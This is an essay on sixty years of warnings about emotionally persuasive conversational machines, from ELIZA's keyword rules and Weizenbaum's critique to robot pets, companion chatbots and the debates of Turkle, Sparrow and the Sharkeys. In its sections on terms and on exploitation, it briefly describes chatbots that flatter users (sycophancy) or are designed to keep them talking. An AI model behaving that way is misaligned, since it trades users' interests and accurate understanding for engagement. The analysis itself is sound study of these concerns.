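# Six decades of warnings about emotionally persuasive conversational machines

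## The machines and the terms, from ELIZA to AI companions

Emotionally persuasive conversational machines are programs and robots whose responses to people look like understanding or affection. The earliest famous one, ELIZA, ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s and imitated a psychotherapist over a typewriter. Its successors include robotic pets, voice assistants and the chatbots in which millions of people now confide. For sixty years critics have warned that people will trust, love or obey such machines more than the machines deserve. Defenders answer that the machines comfort people who have little other comfort, and that the alarm is old. Which side the evidence favours depends partly on what the critic predicted and partly on the machine, since the machines of 1976 were very different from those of 2026.

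### One ELIZA exchange, step by step

Joseph Weizenbaum, a German American computer scientist, wrote ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. The user typed a statement on a typewriter connected to a shared mainframe, and the reply came back on the same typewriter in capital letters. *ELIZA*, the 1966 paper that introduced the program, includes a sample conversation and the rules behind it, so a reader can work out by hand how the program produced most of its replies.

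The user's third line in the sample is "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA scanned it from left to right, looking up each word in a small dictionary of keywords. The program treated commas and full stops as phrase boundaries. "Well" was not a keyword, so when the program reached the comma, it discarded everything up to that point. The next word, "my", was a keyword, and the script gave it a substitute ("your") and a rank of 2. In the same pass, the program replaced "me" with "you", so the text became "your boyfriend made you come here".

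When a sentence contains several keywords, the program uses the one with the highest rank. The boyfriend sentence had no keyword competing with "my", but in Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me," both "I" and "everybody" may be keywords, and "I" comes first. People who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so the script writer ranks "everybody" higher, and the program can answer "Who in particular are you thinking of".

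Each keyword has a list of decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into numbered parts. A 0 in a template stands for any number of words, including none. The first template for "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), which requires a family word such as "mother" somewhere after "your". The script does not tag "boyfriend" as a family word, so the match failed and the program moved on to (0 YOUR 0), which fits any sentence containing "your". Part 1 was empty, part 2 was "your", and part 3 was "boyfriend made you come here".

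A reassembly rule then built the reply. The first rule under that template, (YOUR 3), prints "your" and then part 3, which produced "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The program also moved a marker to the next rule on the list, so the next sentence to fit the template would get "Why do you say your" followed by its own part 3. The program reused a rule only after it had gone through the whole list.

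Because "my" was the highest-ranking keyword, ELIZA also put a copy of the sentence through one of the four templates on its MEMORY list and stored the result without showing it to the user. Many turns later the user typed a single word, "Bullies", which contains no keyword. ELIZA printed the oldest sentence in its store, asking whether this had "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program had not connected the two remarks, though the reply reads as if a therapist had. The choice of template did not depend on meaning either. Weizenbaum described it as random, but Hay, in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, reports from the recovered source code that it depended on a number computed from the last word of the user's input.

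If the program finds no keyword and no stored sentence is due, it replies with one of four stock remarks, including "Please go on" and "What does that suggest to you".

ELIZA's original code closely matches its published description. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) report running the program on an emulated 1960s computer in December 2024, using an early printout of the code found in Weizenbaum's archive in 2021. The program reproduced the 1966 conversation except at two points, where this version lacked features that Weizenbaum's paper describes.

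### Why a therapist

ELIZA is an engine that runs separate scripts, and the therapist's lines come from one called DOCTOR. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who have studied the archive, count at least five versions of ELIZA and several other scripts, including one for tutoring mathematics.

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because people accept apparent ignorance from one. DOCTOR imitates a follower of the psychologist Carl Rogers, whose method was to reflect clients' statements back to them. Suppose, Weizenbaum wrote, that someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats". The patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats, and supplies the knowledge, insight and reasoning that seem to lie behind it. The same reply from a travel agent would not create this illusion.

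ELIZA's users therefore supplied most of the meaning themselves, through an ordinary habit of mind. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, stresses that people interpret every conversation this way and could not manage without doing so. Shrager also argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study that habit and never meant to invent a chatbot. The title of Weizenbaum's paper, which includes the phrase "the study of natural language communication", and an unpublished outline of experiments both support this reading, though Weizenbaum later told an interviewer, more simply, that he had been playing with an illusion.

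ELIZA was more convincing than its machinery seemed to warrant. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He also wrote that a program could easily seem to deserve belief, and warned that "a certain danger lurks there." According to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, students and colleagues who tried the program in his office soon began confessing their problems to it. The tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its words look human is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum later argued that some human roles should never be given to machines.

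### What each generation could do

PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby introduced in 1972, played a paranoid patient. Like ELIZA, it followed hand-written rules, but it also had a crude model of its own mood. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) explains that PARRY's replies turned hostile when its anger level rose. The paper credits PARRY as the first program to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. The role helped here too, since few people expect a paranoid patient to answer questions directly.

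Robots had bodies, so they could suggest feelings through movement, without conversation. In 1999, Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog that walked and reacted to touch and sound. Paro, a furry robot seal developed by the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata, moves and cries when someone strokes it. It went into hospitals and care homes, many of which cared for people with dementia.

Voice assistants were designed to finish each exchange quickly. Apple's Siri, released in 2011, and rivals such as Amazon's Alexa could answer spoken questions on almost any subject and carry out small tasks. Shum and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, saw the lack of emotional engagement as Siri's chief limitation. Microsoft's answer was XiaoIce, a social chatbot released in May 2014, which had 100 million users by the time they wrote. They measured its success by the number of conversational turns per session.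 In one of their examples, a user asks XiaoIce the time. It chats before answering, then keeps the conversation going by asking whether the user is planning a trip. Its weakness was that its personality drifted over long conversations. Luka's app Replika, released in 2017, gave each user a single character to name, shape and talk to for months.

Today's chatbots use language models. Given the conversation so far, a language model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is finished. The probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of text and then on people's judgments of which replies are better. A person wrote every rule in ELIZA's script, and a reader can trace each reply to a line of it. Shrager notes that training takes the place of the script's author in a language model.

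Language models change what the old warnings are about. ELIZA needed a role that made its ignorance look like technique. A language model can talk about boats at length and mostly correctly, whether as a therapist, a travel agent or a boyfriend. In 2024 Shrager still thought that such models were as lost as ELIZA once a conversation changed direction, but that is no longer true. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2024 it could hold spoken conversations and remember facts about a user between conversations. People disagree about whether any of this amounts to understanding, but a user who relies on a language model for information is not making the mistake that a user of ELIZA would have made.

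### How many people use them as companions

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on how use is defined. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University ran in May, classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". This broad label covers anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, from romantic chat to simple amusement. Of this group, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, which is about 8% of adult internet users.

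About a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026), but fewer used them for emotional support or companionship. In *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), Pew found that 42% of adults used them to look things up, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support.

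The figures are higher among young people and, in the one case where two comparable surveys exist, rising. The Washington Times (2026) reported a study by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The newest international figure comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third of them had used AI as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

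Most companion use happens outside apps sold as companions. In the Elon survey, 83% of the companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around invented characters. A definition limited to apps sold as companions would therefore miss most of the subject.

### Terms

Writers on these machines often use the same word for different things. The table fixes the main ones.

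| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Warning | A published statement that a kind of talking machine will or may do harm |
| Prediction | The part of a warning that events could show to be true or false |
| Safeguard | A rule, design feature or practice that someone proposes in order to prevent the harm |
| ELIZA effect | The tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its words look human |
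| Social robot | A physical machine that responds to people as a companion, pet or carer would |
| Companion chatbot | A conversational program that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant |
| Emotional dependence | Reliance on a machine for comfort that the user finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other parts of life |
| Persuasion | Changing what someone believes or does by communication, honest or not |
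| Manipulation | Influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment |
| Sycophancy | A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest |
| Disclosure rule | A requirement to tell users that they are dealing with a machine |
| Role prohibition | A rule that machines may not perform a given human role, such as therapist |

The definition of emotional dependence is deliberately strict. Attachment counts as dependence only if the person also finds the habit hard to cut back and it has pushed other things out of their life. In the Elon survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss their conversations with AI about personal matters "a lot". That answer shows attachment, but it doesn't establish either of the other conditions. The term "persuasion" implies no blame. A chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit by giving accurate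 figures has not manipulated them.

### Misjudgment, injury and exploitation

Warnings about these machines also make three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Weizenbaum thought in 1966 that people would misjudge a machine by crediting it with understanding, and then with sound judgment, that it did not have. He is right if people hold false beliefs about the machine or rely on it where they should not, even if nobody suffers as a result.

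A warning of injury is a claim that people will end up lonelier, dependent, ill or dead. The claim can be true even if nobody is mistaken about the machine. A widower may know that the seal on his lap is a robot and still see less of his neighbours because of it. Someone may also believe that a chatbot loves them and come to no harm.

Exploitation needs another party with a motive, such as a swindler, a government, or a company that earns more the longer its users talk. It is hard to detect from surveys of users, partly because the user may be well informed and content throughout.

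The Elon survey includes answers relevant to each claim, though they vary in strength as evidence. Of the companion users, 39% agreed that AI understands them better than most people do. That belief would have been plainly wrong about ELIZA, but with a current model it may be either an error or a fair report of good advice. Fifteen per cent said that the chatbot at times makes them feel less in touch with reality, which is a report of possible injury, but the answer doesn't show how severe or lasting it was. And 27% said that the chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. This is a suspicion about design that users are badly placed to confirm, and a company's own targets and experiments would be much better evidence.

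The remedies also differ. A disclosure rule is meant to prevent misjudgment. It does not change a seller's incentives, and it can prevent injury only if knowing that the companion is a machine changes how people feel and act towards it.

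## Weizenbaum's view: some human roles should not be given to machines

Between 1962 and 1976, Weizenbaum published three distinct warnings about programs that seem to understand, and only the last said that machines should be kept out of some human roles. He first objected to programmers who fool people, and then to the unearned trust people place in fluent programs. His third warning is the best known and the hardest to check against events. In the 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that a computer should not be a therapist or a judge even if it could do the work.

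### From fooled observers to misplaced trust

Weizenbaum's first paper, "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", appeared in the trade magazine Datamation in 1962, while he was working for General Electric. It described a simple strategy for gomoku, a board game in which players try to place five stones in a row. The program's moves gave what he called a "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". The paper's opening, which Shrager reprints, attacks AI research. Weizenbaum borrowed an observation from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that people find a machine's behaviour intelligent as long as they cannot see how the machine produces it, and feel a little fooled once they can. He concluded that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is out to fool people. He proposed a mock measure of the program's success, the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to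 catch on.

In this picture, nobody comes to much harm, and an explanation is enough to end the illusion. Weizenbaum provided one by publishing the strategy. Decades later he said the paper had established his status as "a charlatan or con man", though one who "freely stated" the trick (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

The 1966 ELIZA paper opens by saying that once someone explains a program, "its magic crumbles away". In the discussion section, Weizenbaum observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever was responsible had to judge how far to believe it, much as ELIZA's users did. The misplaced belief he feared in those users could therefore affect anyone who acted on computer output.

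ELIZA kept conversations going by hiding what it had failed to understand. Weizenbaum's remedy was to design its successors to reveal it. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) includes a conversation with a new version that did. The user types in formulas for the area of a circle and of a sphere, states that the radius of a ball is 10, and asks for the ball's area. The program has no information about what shape a ball is, so it asks whether it may assume a circle. The user answers "no" to a circle and "yes" to a sphere, and the program prints the area. The user can then see that the program had to be told the ball's shape.

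The 1967 paper contains no moral objection to machine therapy. Weizenbaum wrote that psychotherapy was "not my field". He noted that Colby, the psychiatrist who later wrote PARRY, proposed to use conversational programs with real patients. Weizenbaum predicted only that technical problems would delay this for a very long time.

By 1972, Weizenbaum's concern was moral. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* argued that a technology's direct effects matter less than its effect on how people see themselves. His example was the microscope, which made the germ theory of disease possible. That theory undercut the belief that illness was God's punishment and so helped weaken the Church. He feared that the computer would persuade people that they too were machines. He also complained that technologists ask "will it work?" where a simple man would ask "is it good?" Better design could not resolve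 his concern, because a program that worked perfectly might persuade people even more.

### The secretary who asked for privacy

The most famous evidence for Weizenbaum's concern is a story about his secretary, which seems to have first appeared in print in the 1967 paper. She had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to try it. Weizenbaum wrote that she knew she was talking to a machine. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He offered the anecdote as proof of how well the program kept up its illusion of understanding.

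The 1976 book describes almost the same events, though the "long period of time" has become "many months" and Weizenbaum only summarizes the secretary's words. But he draws a much darker lesson from them. He now tells the story to show how deeply people became emotionally involved with the program, and he concludes that short exposure to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

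Later writers added more to the story. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, the secretary "insisted" that Weizenbaum leave. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* adds that she wanted to continue the conversation in private. That motive is a natural guess, but Weizenbaum's 1967 account gives only her question.

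The secretary in Weizenbaum's anecdote was probably real. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, considered whether she was invented or a composite, and in August 2024 they added that they were now fairly certain of her name. They considered the same question about the "young lady" of the published sample conversation, whom later writers have often confused with the secretary. Their archival work shows that someone edited that conversation before publication. In a draft from March 1965 the user hopes to get along with "father", but in the 1966 paper with "my mother". This editing is a reason not to rely on the exact words of the anecdote.

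Even if the story is accurate, the secretary's request has several possible explanations. Weizenbaum, who was in the room, was her boss. ELIZA also typed its conversations on paper, and people like to be alone when they write in a diary, even though they don't think it understands them. Weizenbaum's instructions may have played a part too. He told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. He didn't record whether his secretary received these instructions, but someone who followed them would have had good reason to want privacy.

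The anecdote is decent evidence that a person can confide in a program while knowing what it is. It barely supports the word "delusional", because Weizenbaum did not report that she believed anything false. One case also cannot show how common such behaviour was, how long it lasted or whether it hurt anyone.

The reaction of psychiatrists is better evidence of misjudgment, because they were professionals who said openly what they thought the program could do. In an interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum told the writer Pamela McCorduck that many psychiatrists around Cambridge became "instant converts" and kept urging him to develop the program for clinical use. But they were wrong only if the program could not have been made useful to patients, and nobody had tested that.

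### The experiments that Weizenbaum never ran

Weizenbaum had sketched a much better way to find out what users believed. In the 1966 paper he proposed experiments in which participants would think that a human in another room was typing ELIZA's replies. The experimenter would then make the program worse in controlled steps to find the point at which they stopped believing this. Other participants would know from the start that they were talking to a machine, as the secretary did, but there would be many of them, and the experimenter would ask what the conversation had led them to believe about it. Weizenbaum also wanted to measure how much depended on the instructions that participants received beforehand.

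An unpublished outline for a companion paper, in Weizenbaum's archive, opens by describing how people often feel understood when the listener has grasped only a fragment of what they said. Shrager reports that the outline goes on to describe experiments on conversation and how people correct it, and that it apparently never got beyond a draft. Others came closer to carrying out such experiments. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to hold one side of a conversation constant while they studied the other. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel examined how people made sense of a chatbot's replies, but did not publish the results.

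Shrager rereads ELIZA as a platform for studying misinterpretation. This usefully connects Weizenbaum the cheerful engineer of 1966 with Weizenbaum the moralist of 1976, because if people can misread these programs in dangerous ways, someone ought to study how. Studying misinterpretation was one of his aims, but probably not the only one, even at the start. In 1966 he hoped that a later ELIZA would build a model of its user's beliefs and catch contradictions in them. In 1967 he wrote that much of the motivation for the work came from attempts to make a computer understand what people typed.

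Weizenbaum never collected data on how conversational programs affect people's minds. When he wrote about those effects in 1976, he relied on anecdotes and his own observation.

### The argument of 1976

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to reduce the book to a short argument. In his summary, Weizenbaum holds that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than "whole persons" and that computers can never fully understand human problems, so we should not use computers for tasks that require understanding and empathy.

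This is close, but it makes Weizenbaum's case sound like a bet that machines will stay weak. He had written in the book that he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He had also allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in law and psychiatry, though "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A version that fits these passages has four premises:

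1. What someone can understand about other people depends on the life that they have lived.
2. A computer's experience of the world must differ from a human being's. In some human affairs its intelligence will therefore always be alien, however great it becomes.
3. Therapy and judging are among those affairs, because they call for one person to understand another as a whole person.
4. Treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanizes them, and that is wrong.

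The conclusion is that computers ought not to be therapists or judges, even where they would decide correctly.

Progress in AI does not by itself refute this argument. A chatbot that gave better advice than most therapists would not disprove any of the four premises. But the second premise looks weaker than it did. Weizenbaum had in mind a machine that learned from its own experience of the world, whereas a language model learns from what people have written about theirs. It still has no childhood and no body, but it is less obviously "alien".

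Weizenbaum had himself raised another difficulty. In 1967 he argued that nobody fully understands anyone else, because that would require sharing the other person's entire life. People understand one another well enough for some purpose, and he thought machines should be held to the same standard. He wrote that a machine dealing with ideas foreign to it was no more handicapped than he was, as a man, in trying to understand "female jealousy". If a male therapist may treat a jealous woman, a difference in life experience cannot be enough to disqualify a machine. The 1967 paper also suggests a reply, because it notes that all people share some formative experiences, such as having been born of mothers. The third premise therefore depends on whether therapy requires those shared experiences. Weizenbaum needed an argument that it does, because a machine's lack of them does not show that they are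 necessary.

Weizenbaum had another reason for not letting machines serve as judges. In a 1972 passage that Berry quotes, he warned that when no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it. Buchanan's answer was to build programs that can show their reasoning, and to expect managers to understand and overrule them. This is a good answer to the worry about responsibility, and it resembles Weizenbaum's own redesign of ELIZA, but it does not address the argument about whole persons.

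### McCarthy's question: what if it cures people?

The sharpest challenge came from John McCarthy of Stanford, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum (1976) replied that April in *A Response to John McCarthy*. By Weizenbaum's account, both men agreed that psychotherapy is sometimes worth practising, and McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine doing it if it cured people.

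Weizenbaum began by comparing computer therapy to lobotomy, the surgical cutting of connections in the front of the brain. Lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, he wrote, but he asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He accepted that all surgeons must keep a psychological distance from patients to cut into living flesh, but said that over the years many come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects. He thought patients must never be led to see themselves this way, and he feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image". The gravest harm, in his view, would be to human culture, because machine therapy would spread an impoverished idea of what a human being is.

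The lobotomy comparison supports McCarthy's position more than Weizenbaum's. Lobotomy was a bad treatment because of what it did to patients, and anyone who measured more than the original symptoms could find that out. The example shows that "cure" needs a broad definition, but not that a treatment can be wrong when its results are good on every measure.

Weizenbaum's claim about self-image is more serious, because symptom scores could miss the harm it describes. But he offered it as a fear, without evidence from patients. He also doubted that machine therapy could cure anyone in a "sufficiently encompassing" sense of the word. If that sense excludes any treatment that leads patients to see themselves as objects, and machine therapy "necessarily" does so, then machine therapy cannot cure anyone by definition, and McCarthy's question goes unanswered. If the claim is instead a prediction, it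 can be wrong, and McCarthy was entitled to ask for evidence.

Weizenbaum's reply does not address cases where the alternative to a machine therapist is no help at all. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* recalls fierce arguments at the time over whether a machine should act as therapist even then. This comparison also supports McCarthy's side, because someone who gets no help is not being treated as a whole person either.

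Weizenbaum had the stronger case on other points. McCarthy repeatedly traced the book's positions to "new left" politics, but they would not be false even if they came from there. McCarthy also said one of the book's main points was that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans, but Weizenbaum could quote a page on which he had written nearly the opposite.

### Other reviewers

Buchanan's main complaint was that "whole person" is too vague to apply. He pointed out that we sometimes want institutions to treat us as anonymous, as when we vote. This is a strong objection to the fourth premise as it stands. The premise needs to specify which dealings call for whole-person treatment, and Weizenbaum concedes in his remarks about surgeons that even some medical ones do not, at least for the length of an operation.

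Buchanan was more troubled by Weizenbaum's question about why anyone should have to explain a refusal to do dangerous research. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to refuse when an inner voice told them that something was wrong. Buchanan replied that we don't know what another person's conscience says, so we are not necessarily safer just because we know they consulted it. Weizenbaum's position is defensible as personal advice, and he said he was not asking others to adopt his criteria. But a ban on using machines in certain roles binds everyone, including patients who would like to use them, and those patients are owed reasons they can examine.

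Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, was both harsher and more generous. His review, which he sent to The New York Times and included in a message to McCarthy titled *Weizenbaum book* (1976), described the book's arguments about the limits of machines as mainly assertions of "personal faith". He was persuaded by one point, that compassion and judgment draw on a lifetime of being human and of "having shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would have such a life, so many realms would remain uniquely human. This is the strongest support that any of the three critics gave Weizenbaum, since it accepts his first two premises and much of the third. Lederberg added that the people we trust for moral guidance should have to meet the same standard, which is awkward for a rule that would exclude every machine but admit any human therapist, however cold.

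Lederberg also rejected the book's suggestion that a mechanical view of human beings leads towards atrocity. Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany at 13, and the experience influenced his view. Lederberg answered that the worst tyrannies, including the Nazis, were convinced that human beings had a special vital essence and that their own people had more of it. The history supports Lederberg, at least against any simple version of the claim. His objection does not refute Weizenbaum's narrower fear that patients might come to think less of themselves.

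### Which parts could evidence refute?

Several of Weizenbaum's claims are predictions, though he rarely presented them that way. The table lists them alongside the moral claim, each with a finding that would count against it.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Brief use of a simple program can cause delusional thinking in normal people | Users who confide in the program still describe it accurately when someone asks them |
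| Patients of a machine therapist come to see themselves as objects | Their view of themselves changes no more for the worse than that of patients with human therapists |
| People stop taking responsibility for decisions that a program makes | Officials and doctors go on questioning and overruling its output |
| Machine therapy gives a whole culture a poorer idea of what humans are | Attitudes hold steady over decades in places where its use is common |
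| Machines ought not to be therapists or judges even if they decide correctly | No measurement |

The claim about patients is the easiest to test well, since researchers could randomly assign people to a human or a machine and ask both groups the same questions. The cultural claim is far harder to test, because if the damage reaches people who never use a machine therapist, a trial won't detect it when the comparison group lives in the same culture. Weizenbaum thought the main harm would be cultural, so a run of successful trials would not have satisfied him, and his objection would have been reasonable.

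A critic can dispute Weizenbaum's moral claim by asking what "whole person" means, or whether the rule would also forbid a self-help book. But outcome data can neither refute nor confirm the claim, because he meant the prohibition to cover even safe chatbots. If a chatbot harms a patient, that is a reason to keep that chatbot away from patients, as McCarthy would have agreed, but the reason would not apply to a safer one.

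## The social-robot critics' view: simulated affection deceives and replaces

Weizenbaum worried about machines in jobs that call for understanding. From the late 1990s, other critics worried about machines made purely for companionship. Companies were selling robot dogs, cats and babies as friends, and engineers proposed giving them to lonely old people. The critics feared that a robot that acts as if it cares would lead people to believe that it does, and would give other people an excuse to stay away. The first claim is that users misjudge the robot and the second is that they are harmed, so the two need different evidence.

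### Turkle: people come to expect less of one another

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, taught courses with Weizenbaum at MIT in the 1970s and did not at first share his alarm. Turkle (2007) recalls in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* that ELIZA had seemed to her no more threatening than an interactive diary. She thought its users could see the difference between the program and a person and chose to talk to it anyway.

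Turkle's book *The Second Self* (1984) described how the first children to grow up with electronic games made sense of them. Earlier children had decided that a wind-up toy was not alive once they realised it did not move of its own accord. Children with a toy that played tic-tac-toe asked instead whether it could think on its own. They concluded that computers were people's "nearest neighbors" in intelligence, and that emotion set people apart. Turkle expected later generations to learn more about how computers worked, and thought they might then find them less impressive. By her own account, within only a few years children and adults had instead learned to ignore how the machines worked and to form relationships with them based on how they behaved.

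The next toys seemed to have emotions as well. The Tamagotchi, a craze of 1997, was a creature on a tiny screen that died if its owner neglected it. The Furby, a furry talking robot, seemed to learn English from its owner. Turkle gave Furbies to 30 schoolchildren, and when the robots began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". She concluded that people become attached to a machine by taking care of it. Robots also press what she calls our "Darwinian buttons" when they make eye contact or follow someone across a room, and people respond as if they were in a relationship.

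Turkle worried most about the effect on relationships between people. A graduate student told her that she would trade in her boyfriend for a sophisticated robot if it produced "caring behavior". At a Darwin exhibition in 2005, Turkle's 14-year-old daughter looked at a motionless Galápagos turtle and said the museum could have used a robot. Turkle (2006) drew on the museum visit in *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* to predict that after several generations of computer culture, simulation will seem natural and authenticity will lose its value.

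These stories are weak evidence of a trend. The girl's point about the turtle was reasonable because it was doing nothing, and a person who doesn't care whether an exhibit is alive may still care very much whether a friend is. The prediction is also hard to test without a definition of authenticity. The Society Pages, a sociology site, criticizes Turkle's *Alone Together* (2011) for never systematically defining the word and mostly treating it as the opposite of simulation.

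Turkle's point is clearer in her conversation with Richard, a former colleague left severely disabled by a car accident. Some of his carers had been cruel. One pulled him by the hair and another dragged him by his tubes. He said a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the sadistic carer, because that person "had a story" and he could find out about it. For Richard, being with a person, even a cruel one, preserved a certain dignity, though another patient might reasonably choose the robot.

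### Sparrow's deception argument

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, turned this unease into an argument. His target was AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which one advertisement called "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argued that it was wrong to offer such robots to lonely old people as companions. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, which he wrote with the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, extended the argument to robot carers. Taken together, the two papers have five premises:

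1. Robots feel nothing, and this will remain true for the foreseeable future.
2. The most important benefits of a pet or a friend come from a relationship with a being that has experiences of its own.
3. People who seem to get those benefits from a robot must believe, consciously or not, that it has feelings.
4. Comfort that rests on this false belief does not make their lives better.
5. It is wrong to create such beliefs on purpose, or to sell a product that will foreseeably create them.

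It follows that nobody should design or supply robots as companions.

The papers give two reasons for the fourth premise. One is that we have a weak duty to see the world accurately. The more important one is that most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. Sparrow asks readers to imagine connecting their grandparents to a virtual-reality machine that lets them experience parties, ballroom dances and skiing trips while they lie in a drab nursing-home room. He expects few readers to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents agree to it.

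Sparrow calls the owners' mistake foolish rather than unethical, and reserves moral blame for designers, manufacturers and those who hand the robots out. He does not object to a robot dog as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top. He concedes that his argument would no longer apply if a robot acquired a real personality, a concession Weizenbaum would not have made about machines acting as therapists or judges.

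The argument softened between the two papers. In 2002 Sparrow wrote that illusory experiences do not count for anything in a human life. In 2006 the Sparrows accepted that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. The later position is more plausible, but it makes the conclusion harder to reach, because great comfort might outweigh a small mistake.

### Which premises are weakest?

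The premise about false belief is the most open to objection. Sparrow accepts that owners usually know their pet is a robot, but he infers that those who love it as they would a real animal must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. An owner therefore couldn't disprove the charge by correctly describing the pet as a robot.

People in Turkle's own research give reasons for their comfort that don't depend on such a belief. Jonathan, a 74-year-old in a Massachusetts nursing home, said he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person because "the robot wouldn't criticize me." He was right, and the robot's lack of a mind was an advantage. Another resident, Andy, fits Sparrow's account better, because seeing his robot doll's face in the morning made him feel as if somebody were watching over him.

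The Sparrows anticipated part of this objection in a footnote. They wrote that people who are under no illusion may enjoy a robot, but that the benefit is unlikely to be large or to last, and they compared it to the pleasure of an interesting view from a window. Their claim about the size and duration of the benefit is empirical, so a trial could test it.

Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield shared many of Sparrow's worries but rejected the fifth premise as a general rule. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, they point out that puppeteers also make small children believe that puppets have minds, often with their parents' help, and nobody objects. An optical illusion that entertains people on paper becomes a crime when someone paints it on a road to make drivers crash. In their view, the illusion that a robot has feelings becomes harmful when it lures a child into a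 false relationship or leads parents to overrate the robot. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) again focused on consequences and suggested legislation to prevent the harmful ones. If they are right, the case against a particular robot depends on evidence about how it affects people.

The premise that false comfort does not improve a life also supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Sparrow's virtual-reality machine is disturbing because it takes over the grandparents' whole lives, whereas a robot seal sits on someone's lap for part of an afternoon. Relief from distress also seems good for a person whatever its cause. If a woman with dementia stops crying because she thinks the seal is pleased to see her, she is better off for that hour, though a visit from her son might have been better.

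Sparrow replies that if accuracy does not matter, it would be simpler to give lonely old people antidepressants or opiates than to build them robot dogs. But doctors do give drugs to people in distress, and most of us object only when the drugs replace care. The same is true of the seal. The deception looks minor if the son still visits, and if the seal replaces his visits, their loss matters more than the deception.

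### Fewer visits, fewer cleaners

The Sparrows' argument about replacement does not depend on what people believe about the robots. They pointed out that for many frail people, the cleaner or the person who helps them wash is the only regular company. Staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so the Sparrows suspected that managers would "inevitably" use robots to replace staff rather than help them, whatever the designers intended.

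Yet in the same paper the Sparrows considered it "exceedingly unlikely" that robots would do much lifting, washing or fetching in the near-to-medium future. They also doubted that robots could undercut workers who were already very badly paid. Their prediction about staff therefore depended on technology they did not expect to see soon. Prescott, in *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care*, calls this a slippery slope argument and objects that ethicists have not established how likely the slide is, or looked hard enough at what might stop it. His objection about likelihood is fair, but the Sparrows did name a cause, pressure on costs, which existed with or without robots.

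The Sharkeys' paper on elder care, *Granny and the robots*, is more hopeful. It quotes a woman who found her husband in hospital close to tears because he had spent an hour and a half asking for a bottle to urinate in. A robot wheelchair that took him to the toilet on command would have spared him that. The Sharkeys still mainly fear the loss of human contact. An adult child who can visit by remote-controlled robot may be less likely to visit in person, and a family may feel less guilty because Granny has "the robot to talk to". In support, the paper cites a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago, in which the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, though early dementia may itself cause people to withdraw.

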